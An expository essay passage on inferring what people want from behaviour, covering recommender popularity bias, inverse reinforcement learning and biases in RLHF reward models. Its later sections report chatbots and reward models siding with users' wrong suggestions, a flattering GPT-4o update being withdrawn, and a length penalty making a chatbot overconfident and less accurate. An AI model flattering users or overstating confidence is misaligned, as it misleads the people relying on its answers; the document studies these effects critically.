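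Popularity can also be part of what people want. Krumme and colleagues mention reading a book because a friend recommended it and it would be nice to discuss it together. That choice is partly a convention, and an equally good book that none of the reader's friends had read would serve her worse.

Correcting for particular causes of popularity, such as position or visible counts, therefore seems better than penalising popularity itself. This requires more information than a penalty does, and many public datasets don't record what the site displayed. Chaney and colleagues recommend that sites log information about the recommender alongside users' behaviour, so that researchers can later try to separate the recommender's influence from users' own behaviour.

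### Popularity in language-model recommenders

Some newer recommenders prompt a language model to suggest items, often with a description of what the user has liked. The model may never have trained on the site's clicks, but its training data contains far more text about famous films and books than about obscure ones, so popularity can still influence its suggestions.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether language-model recommenders favor popular items. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) divides items into those that appear more and less often than average in its data, compares how often each group occurs among the models' correct and incorrect predictions, and concludes that popularity bias persists. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found less popularity bias in language-model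 recommenders than in traditional ones, and a further reduction with careful prompting. Both findings can be true, because a language model can match a little-known novel to a reader by its themes or style, which a system trained only on clicks can't do if hardly anyone has clicked on the novel, but the language model may still have learned more about famous novels.

A model may make more errors on unpopular items because it knows less about them, not because it prefers popular ones. Questions with known answers allow a clearer test. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 language models on multiple-choice questions and used Wikipedia data to measure each option's popularity. It found that models tended to choose popular options over less popular correct ones. The tendency was strongest in a set of questions called "Popular Trap" and reversed in a control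 set.

One of the study's measures is the popularity of the model's answer minus the popularity of the correct answer. This difference has to be compared with the result of random guessing, which can also be positive. Suppose the correct option has a popularity of 0.2 and the three wrong ones have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Random guesses would have an average popularity of 0.575, which is 0.375 above the correct option, even with no preference for popular options. A model's choice among the wrong answers is therefore more informative than the fact that its wrong answers are more popular than the right one.

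A popular film may be exactly what the user would enjoy, whereas a wrong quiz answer is wrong however popular it is. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, a January 2026 paper, describes research on popularity bias in language-model recommenders as underdeveloped, and it is too early to say whether these recommenders will make popular items more or less dominant overall.

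### Clicks that people regret

A click may not show what the user wants, even when position and popularity didn't influence it. For example, people watch one more video when they had meant to go to bed. These errors are systematic, so collecting more clicks doesn't average them out.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having two decision systems. One acts on impulse, and the other weighs the value of continuing against other uses of the time. If the next item triggers the impulsive system, the user consumes it. Otherwise the reflective system decides.

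A simplified version shows how this can mislead a platform. Suppose each video is worth 0.6 to a viewer, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if she spent it on something else. On reflection she would stop, but after each video she impulsively watches another with probability *p*. Once she starts, she watches 1/(1 − *p*) videos on average. If *p* is 0.5, she watches two and loses 0.8. If the platform finds videos that are harder to resist but no better, and *p* rises to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 4.

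Suppose instead that the platform makes the videos better, so that each is worth 1.5. She then chooses to keep watching even on reflection, and gains from every video. Viewing time rises in both cases, so a platform that measures only viewing time can't tell the two cases apart, even if it wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement makes users better off depends on which features of the content the platform changes to increase it.

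The sleep campaign has the same ambiguity. Luo and colleagues say the recommender's update corrected a mistaken estimate of users' preferences, and users watched more of what it offered afterward. But the campaign was meant to help people get to bed, and the extra viewing doesn't show whether they were glad to have stayed up.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for users in early 2023 with the most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. The algorithm's political picks were also more hostile to the other side, and users did not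 prefer them to the recent tweets.

The researchers then examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting selection contained less anger and hostility, but may also have contained more tweets that users already agreed with. Stated preferences can also be biased, because people may give the answer they think they should or misjudge what they would enjoy. But these biases probably differ from those in clicks, so when stated preferences and clicks conflict, a platform has reason to suspect that its click data doesn't show what users want.

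## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from behaviour

Click counts show what a platform's users do, which may differ from what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what people want from what they do. It looks for a reward function, which gives a number to everything that can happen, and IRL methods usually assume that people act to earn a high total.

A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour if a program has to outperform the people it learned from, or act somewhere new. For example, a program that copies how a London driver drives will keep left even in Paris, but one that has inferred the driver's goal of arriving unhurt could work out that it should keep right there.

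### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem for a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ, which multiplies a future reward once for each step of delay. The researcher knows all of these and the person's *policy*, meaning what they do in each state. The researcher assumes that the policy is optimal and looks for the reward functions that would make it so.

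Let *P* be the table of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and *P*ₐ the table if they took action *a* everywhere. If *R* lists the reward in each state, then (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* lists the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The policy is optimal if, for every action *a* and in every state,

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

which means that switching to *a* would never lead to a better future. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out, *R* = 0 always satisfies these conditions. Somebody who cares about nothing has no reason to behave differently. Ng and Russell therefore suggested picking a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. That produces a single answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right.

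A program can perform as well as an expert without learning what the expert wanted, so doing the task well doesn't show that it has learned this. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of driving and number of left turns, any policy that matches the expert's average for each feature earns the same total reward on average, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward.

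### The maximum-entropy version

Real people are inconsistent, and often no reward function (apart from trivial ones like zero) makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of optimality with a probability for each whole path:

P(path) = exp(θ · *f*) / *Z*,

where *f* counts the features along the path, θ holds their weights, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax choice model applied to routes instead of single actions. Among all the distributions that match the average features in the data, it has the highest entropy, so it spreads probability over the paths as evenly as the match allows.

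Training finds the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, Σ log P(observed path). For each weight, the slope per trip is the feature's average count in the data minus the average the model predicts. Suppose two routes differ only by a left turn, and drivers take the route with the turn 20% of the time. With a weight of zero, the model predicts 0.5 left turns per trip, while the data contain 0.2. The slope is −0.3, so training lowers the weight until the model also predicts 0.2, which happens at a weight of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

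Applying softmax to whole paths, rather than at each junction, keeps a route's probability from depending on where the roads divide. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Softmax at each junction gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while softmax over whole paths gives each route a third.

The path version has its own problem when outcomes depend on luck. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible results. A guaranteed reward of 1 then has a weight of 2.72, and an even chance of 0 or 2 has a weight of 4.19, so the model predicts that people will choose the gamble 61% of the time even though both options have an average reward of 1. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, adds the reward for randomness to the person's objective at each step and predicts 50%.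 Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the original version to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for softmax at each junction and 72.4% for picking the fastest route.

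These results show that the weights predict routes, but not that they describe what drivers want. None of the 22 features described other drivers, so if taxi drivers avoided certain roads because they were congested, the weights would reflect a dislike of that type of road. Predictions for the same city would still be about as accurate while traffic patterns stayed the same, but they could be badly wrong after a new bridge moved the traffic.

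### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and in the softmax model it has the same effect as doubling β, so choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, unless people's actions affect how long the rewards continue.

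A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 4 for a café and 0 everywhere else. A commuter who stops at the café gets an extra 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on arriving and loses 4 on leaving, one step later. Discounted back to her arrival, that loss is also 3.6, so the two cancel and her total is unchanged. Someone watching her could not tell whether she enjoys arriving and hates leaving or has no feelings about the café.

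*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, might change them unless one knows more about the environment. Shaping is therefore harmless if the roads change, but not if the discount factor γ does. For somebody with a γ of 0.5, these rewards make the same café visit worth 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so a program using them would recommend a detour.

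Another ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by rescaling, potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. A result that never occurs has no effect on the average, so its reward can be anything.

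### Which side of the road

Suppose everyone else in Britain keeps left, so a driver has a collision if and only if they keep right. The driver follows the softmax model with β = 1 and has one of two reward functions.

| | Left, no collision | Left, collision | Right, no collision | Right, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dislikes collisions** | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Likes the left** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

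In Britain, only the first and last columns occur. Keeping left is worth 10 more than keeping right in both rows, so both drivers keep left with probability exp(10)/(exp(10) + 1), or about 99.995%, and each uses the wrong side about once in 22,000 trips. Because these probabilities are the same, no number of British records would favour one explanation over the other. Subtracting 10 from every value in the second row changes no choices, and the rows then differ only in the two columns that never occur in Britain.

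Only those two columns occur in France. The driver who dislikes collisions keeps right 99.995% of the time, while the driver who likes the left keeps left just as often and has a collision on nearly every trip.

To separate the explanations, let *q* be the share of other drivers who keep left, *c* the cost of a collision and *d* the pleasure of being on the left. The chance of a collision is 1 − *q* on the left and *q* on the right, so the log-odds of keeping left are

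*d* + *c*(2*q* − 1).

British records, with *q* = 1, show only that *d* + *c* = 10. The cost *c* could be 10 and the pleasure *d* zero, or the reverse, or both could be 5. French records, with *q* = 0, give *d* − *c*. If the same driver's log-odds in France are −10, then *c* is 10 and *d* is 0.

The researcher has to include *q* in the model and have data in which it varies. If the model includes *q* but all the trips are British, the researcher still has one equation for two unknowns. If the data has equal numbers of trips from both countries but the model omits *q*, the records show an even split between left and right, and the driver seems to have no preference for either side.

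Records of British people driving in Britain and French people driving in France also fit a third explanation, that each nation likes its own side of the road. Trips by British drivers who switch to the right in Calais are better evidence because they count against this explanation. They also avoid the reflection problem, since one visitor has almost no effect on French traffic. But traffic laws change at the border too, so these trips can't separate a fear of collisions from a fear of fines. A researcher could separate them only where traffic and law vary independently, perhaps on a private road.

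### Fitting payoffs to a game

The driving example treats other drivers as part of the environment. *Inverse game theory* instead treats them as players with their own payoffs and looks for payoffs that would explain everyone's behaviour. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) did this in *Computational Rationalization* by combining maximum entropy with regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) applied maximum causal entropy to Markov games, in which the players' actions together determine what happens next.

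Equilibrium play can reveal little about payoffs. Suppose all drivers have the same *c* and *d* and always make the best reply. If everyone keeps left, a driver gets *d* by conforming and −*c* by switching, so the observed play implies only that *c* + *d* is at least zero, which is true even if every payoff is zero. If drivers with the same payoffs all keep right in another country, *c* must also be at least as large as *d*. Behaviour in the two countries therefore shows that no preference for a side outweighs the cost of a collision, but not how large either is.

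Inverse reinforcement learning has more difficulty telling a convention from a simple preference when the convention is well established, because the two differ in the payoffs from failing to match others, and people rarely fail to match. The choices of softmax players, who usually but not always pick the option with the highest payoff, are more informative because these players occasionally make mistakes, and how often they make a mistake depends on how much payoff they lose by it.

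Even a program that knew the payoffs perfectly would need a few observations of local driving to learn which side of the road to drive on, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's cars did.

The players may not have reached an equilibrium either. People in the ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen had no fixed direction and kept bumping into their partners. A researcher using a method that assumes equilibrium play might conclude that they didn't mind the collisions.

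### Reward or irrationality

We could tell the two drivers apart from their trips to France only because the softmax model assumes that people choose better options more often. Suppose another driver gains 10 from each collision but has β = −1, so she usually picks the option she likes least. She keeps left in Britain and right in France, each 99.995% of the time, exactly like the driver who loses 10 from each collision. Their choices would also match in any other country, so more trips would not help us tell them apart.

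Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Behaviour reveals only the policy. Any reward function can produce any policy, given the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

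A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. An explanation has to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that limit, because each needs only a few lines of code in addition to the policy:

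- The person wants nothing and follows the policy automatically.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails perfectly.

A sensible explanation is likely to be longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the policy, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person may judge it differently on different occasions.

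This last step is an acknowledged conjecture, and complexity also depends on the programming language. The result about opposites doesn't need the conjecture, though. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't rule out the driver who wants collisions but is very bad at causing them.

In principle, the risk of acting on an inferred reward function is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a program does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

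#### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the driver who loves collisions.

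Weak assumptions, such as that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, are less useful for interpreting ordinary mistakes. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. She may have underestimated the work, or she may enjoy writing late at night. Both explanations are consistent with rough competence, so the assumption doesn't rule out either one.

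Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the other two tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. The same call fits these opposite goals, but the calculations behind it use different information. Seeing the calculation would show which goal Alice has if the observer knew what each part of it represented. That is hard to work out for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

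Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this an open problem even in a toy world, and more data would not help because the table is already complete.

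A perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour reproduces their mistakes. Doing better than the person is difficult because it requires a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't identify the right one, because a wrong division between wants and mistakes can predict the behaviour just as well.

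Christiano accepts that IRL works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks IRL probably wouldn't be enough for designing a city or running a company. The taxi study fits his claim about narrow domains, though nobody has shown exactly where those domains end.

### Learning people's biases from data

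When the goal of a task is known, people's behaviour shows how they fall short of it. In chess, for example, Maia's developers could train a network to predict blunders because they knew the players were trying to win and could use an engine to identify moves that made winning less likely. Researchers hope to learn people's biases from tasks like these and then correct for them in tasks where the goal is unknown.

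Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people in grid mazes. Each maze had seven squares with positive or negative rewards. The simulated people were either optimal or had one of five biases: two kinds of inconsistency over time, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of these six types also had a noisy version that chose actions by softmax.

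One method learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another was given no rewards. It started from a planner trained to act optimally, and adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The researchers compared these with methods that assumed a planner. They scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it optimised the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six noiseless and six noisy types.

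| Treatment of the planner | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from optimal (two training variants) | 84–87% | 86% |
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planning algorithm, not adjusted to the person | 96% | 48% |

The first four methods used a neural network that plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues concluded that this approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. For an optimal person, the exact algorithm reached 98.1%, while the two learning methods reached about 87% and 86%. The conclusion holds for the noiseless types, but with noise the exact algorithm did far worse than either learning method. Real people are noisy, so the results seem somewhat more favourable to learning than the conclusion suggests.

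When the method without known rewards didn't start from an optimal planner, it collected almost no reward. This is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because nothing then ruled out rewards with the wrong sign. Both successful methods also assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different activities. For example, a chess player's blunders may be little help in predicting how the same person chooses a pension.

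### When the model of people is wrong

Any practical model of human choice will be misspecified, so it matters which errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate worked this out for several standard models. They assumed that the learner has unlimited data and fits a reward using one model of choice, while the person it observes follows another.

The softmax result is fairly encouraging if the aim is only to find the best behaviour. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Young's player, who makes the best reply 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other actions, meets this condition, so a softmax learner would correctly conclude that A is best.

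It would also rate B and C as equally good, although C is the worse mistake. For the softmax model to rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, it must be right about everything except β. The maximum-causal-entropy model can likewise be wrong only about the weight it puts on randomness. A model that assumes people are optimal isn't robust to any error.

Even the weaker guarantee can fail when people influence each other's choices. In the earlier two-option example, 90% of people could end up choosing the slightly worse option because others chose it. The most common choice is then not the best one, and a softmax learner that ignores the influence infers the wrong optimal policy.

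None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor, γ, surprising because researchers often choose it more or less arbitrarily. They also showed that no standard model, even one that describes the person correctly, can guarantee that an inferred reward will still give the right behaviour after the environment changes, as in the case of the driver who likes the left.

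These theorems require exactly the right optimal policies or ranking, but Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct γ would usually give nearly correct answers. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines whether small errors in the model lead to proportionally small errors in the reward.

The driving example shows why they might not. Suppose absent-mindedness puts the driver on the wrong side once in 1,000 trips instead of once in 22,000. The share of trips on the left falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimated gap between left and right falls from 10 to log(999), or about 6.9. When people nearly always do the same thing, estimates of how much they care depend on very rare events, which may have causes the model leaves out.

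### What uncertain decisions reveal

Choices can be more informative when people don't know what will happen. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *q* be the probability of a heart attack given the symptoms, *c* the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − *c* the loss from missing a real case. The expected loss is *c*(1 − *q*) from treating and (1 − *c*)*q* from not treating, so the doctor should treat when *q* is at least *c*.

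If every patient is certain either to have a heart attack or not to have one, all doctors act alike, and the treatment threshold *c* could be anything between 0 and 1. If a doctor treats patients with a 25% chance of a heart attack but not those with a 15% chance, *c* lies between those figures, so she considers a missed heart attack three to six times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Fewer decisions are needed to estimate *c* to a given precision when more patients have probabilities close to it.

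The same reasoning applies to driving. A driver who always makes the better choice keeps left when *d* + *c*(2*q* − 1) is positive, where *d* is her preference for the left, *c* is the collision penalty and *q* is the share of other drivers who keep left. If she slightly prefers the left, with *d* = 2 and *c* = 10, she switches to the right when fewer than 40% of others keep left. Her choices could reveal this preference in a country with no settled convention, but never in Britain or France, where everyone in each country keeps to the same side.

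Laidlaw and Russell also show that decisions made under uncertainty can identify *c* when the decision-maker is not optimal, under certain models of how she falls short. For instance, a doctor might ignore some test results but make the best use of the rest. Their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because they limit in advance what kind of irrationality is possible.

Some biases even make rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a dangerous hole moves away from it regardless of the rewards on the other side, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns where it is. But an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person might conclude that falling into the hole wasn't so bad.

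Experimenters can also create informative choices. In the standard dictator game, a person divides a fixed sum with somebody else. Suppose she has 10 coins, gives away *x* of them (up to half), and values an outcome at

own coins + *a* × other's coins − *b* × gap between them.

Each coin she gives reduces her own total by 1, raises the other's by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it changes the value by −1 + *a* + 2*b*. Someone with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0, who likes others to do well, makes the same choices as someone with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, who dislikes inequality. But given a choice between 3 coins each and 3 for herself with 5 for the other person, the first would pick the unequal split and the second the equal one.

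Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used this idea on a larger scale. They drew both players' payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible choices between two splits, and compared 526 forms of utility function. They warn that if a utility function leaves out a motive, that motive's effect on choices is attributed to the other terms. If the function has no term for altruism, for example, concern for others appears as dislike of inequality, just as fear of collisions appears as a preference for driving on the left in a model with no term for other drivers.

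Most participants gave a positive weight to a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. Participants who predicted other people's choices initially expected them to dislike being behind more. If the fitted utilities are right, people can err in the same direction about each other's motives, so the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to build on can be wrong.

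Stanley and colleagues excluded reputation, reciprocity and social norms to isolate preferences about who gets what. Outside the laboratory, those motives are usually present too, and randomising the payoffs of a single choice doesn't vary what other people do.

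## What reward models learn from human comparisons

Developers infer what makes a good chatbot answer from people's choices, because nobody has written a formula for it. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a network called a *reward model* to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning, because the data contain people's choices but not their reasons. But researchers can change a single feature of an answer and check whether the change affects people's choices and the reward model's scores in the same way.

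### From comparisons to scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax choice model with two options. If *r* is an answer's score, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. A then scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than B. If 60% prefer C to B, C scores 0.41 more than B. A therefore scores 0.98 more than C, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

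A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs one score. Training lowers the average of −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer), which is again the cross-entropy loss. Because the model is a neural network rather than a lookup table, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature that merely accompanies good answers can look like part of what makes them good, no matter how many comparisons there are.

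### Training a chatbot on the scores

The chatbot's training maximises its average score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from its earlier behaviour. This is the penalty that kept some Diplomacy programs close to human play, and the solution has the same form:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/λ),

where π₀ is the chatbot before this stage and π is the chatbot after it.

If A and B were equally likely to begin with, λ = 1 gives A a probability of 80%, the same as the share of people who preferred it. With λ = 0.5 the probability rises to 94%, and with λ = 0.1 the chatbot gives answer B about once in a million times. Small biases in the comparisons can also grow. If 55% of people prefer a bulleted list to a paragraph, a chatbot with λ = 0.1 writes the list 88% of the time.

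### Familiar text

One such bias may be a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them often, and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and measured each answer's typicality by the probability that a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) assigned to it. More typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both well above zero.

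To see what this does in training, let the score be true quality plus α log π₀(*y*), where α is the weight on typicality. Putting this into the formula above gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/λ) exp(quality/λ).

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the exponent acts like a low sampling temperature. If the chatbot originally told one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and α is four times λ, the exponent is 5 and the joke's share rises to 88%. (The measured weights can't go straight into this formula, because the researchers fitted them to likelihood per token rather than to the likelihood of a whole answer.)

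A taste for familiar text is closest to fashion under the two questions that separate value, fashion and convention. Text is familiar because many people have written similar things, which doesn't usually benefit the reader. But plain wording and a sensible order make an answer both more typical and more useful, even when they don't make it more correct, so part of the measured weight on familiarity probably reflects value.

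In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same joke each time, but it gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. This second kind of request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse across creative writing tasks, so the chatbots hadn't lost the ability to give other answers. Further training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example answers, without comparisons, can end up either too uniform or too varied.

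### Length, lists and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

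The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on about 40% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people favoured lists too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did.

The reward models' training data may explain how this happened. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use more technical terms and also give better answers. A reward model that learned this slight tendency accurately would give jargon a small bonus of about 0.18. In a pair that differs only in jargon, nothing offsets the bonus, so the answer with jargon always wins. Counting wins therefore makes a small error in the scores look large, although training with a small λ would magnify the error in the same way.

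Length used to be the best-known of these biases, and developers have worked to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer reward models now have a bias against long answers. The researchers paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one more than twice as long. An older model picked the correct answer far more often when it was long, but several leading models picked it less often, so padding a correct answer could make them choose the wrong one.

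### Agreement with the user

People also tend to choose answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found this tendency in comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They also found that optimising for such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

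Fein and colleagues measured how current reward models respond to a user's opinion. They kept only questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
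| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The older model agreed with the user about as often whether the user was right or wrong. The newer ones agreed less often when the user was wrong, but even the best still did so on about a quarter of those questions. Some of this could be reasonable deference, since a model that had barely ranked the correct answer first might treat the user's suggestion as evidence, as the later diners did with earlier diners' choices in Banerjee's restaurant example. The percentages alone don't show how close the original scores were.

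*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the winner was better or merely more agreeable. This is true of more data of the same kind, but pairs of answers that differ only in how agreeable they are can separate agreeableness from quality if the people judging them know the right answer.

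### Signs of quality, and attempts at correction

Reward models contain information about quality, but a bias sometimes hides it. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers then found and removed the direction in each model's activations that separated hesitant from direct answers. Afterwards, every model tended to favour the direct version of an answer on questions it had ranked correctly, and the hesitant version on questions it had got wrong. The models therefore had some information about when they were likely to be right, which the bias against hesitation had hidden.

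The same method reduced length bias and barely affected general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the method could not make the models side less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them side less with correct ones or get worse in some other way. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining on pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost, and disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

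Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a leading reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or part of a word) in its answers. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when the chatbot was trained without the penalty. Expressing uncertainty takes extra words and also lowers the reward model's score, so a length penalty adds to the existing incentive to leave it out.

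Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal such a shift, because the chatbot learns to write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set can always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough about the trained chatbot to show which had happened. The test in *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real cases where people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Newer tests like this one help find biases in reward models, but they have the same limit.

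### When annotators disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that people share the same preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when raters want different things and the data doesn't record who they are. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

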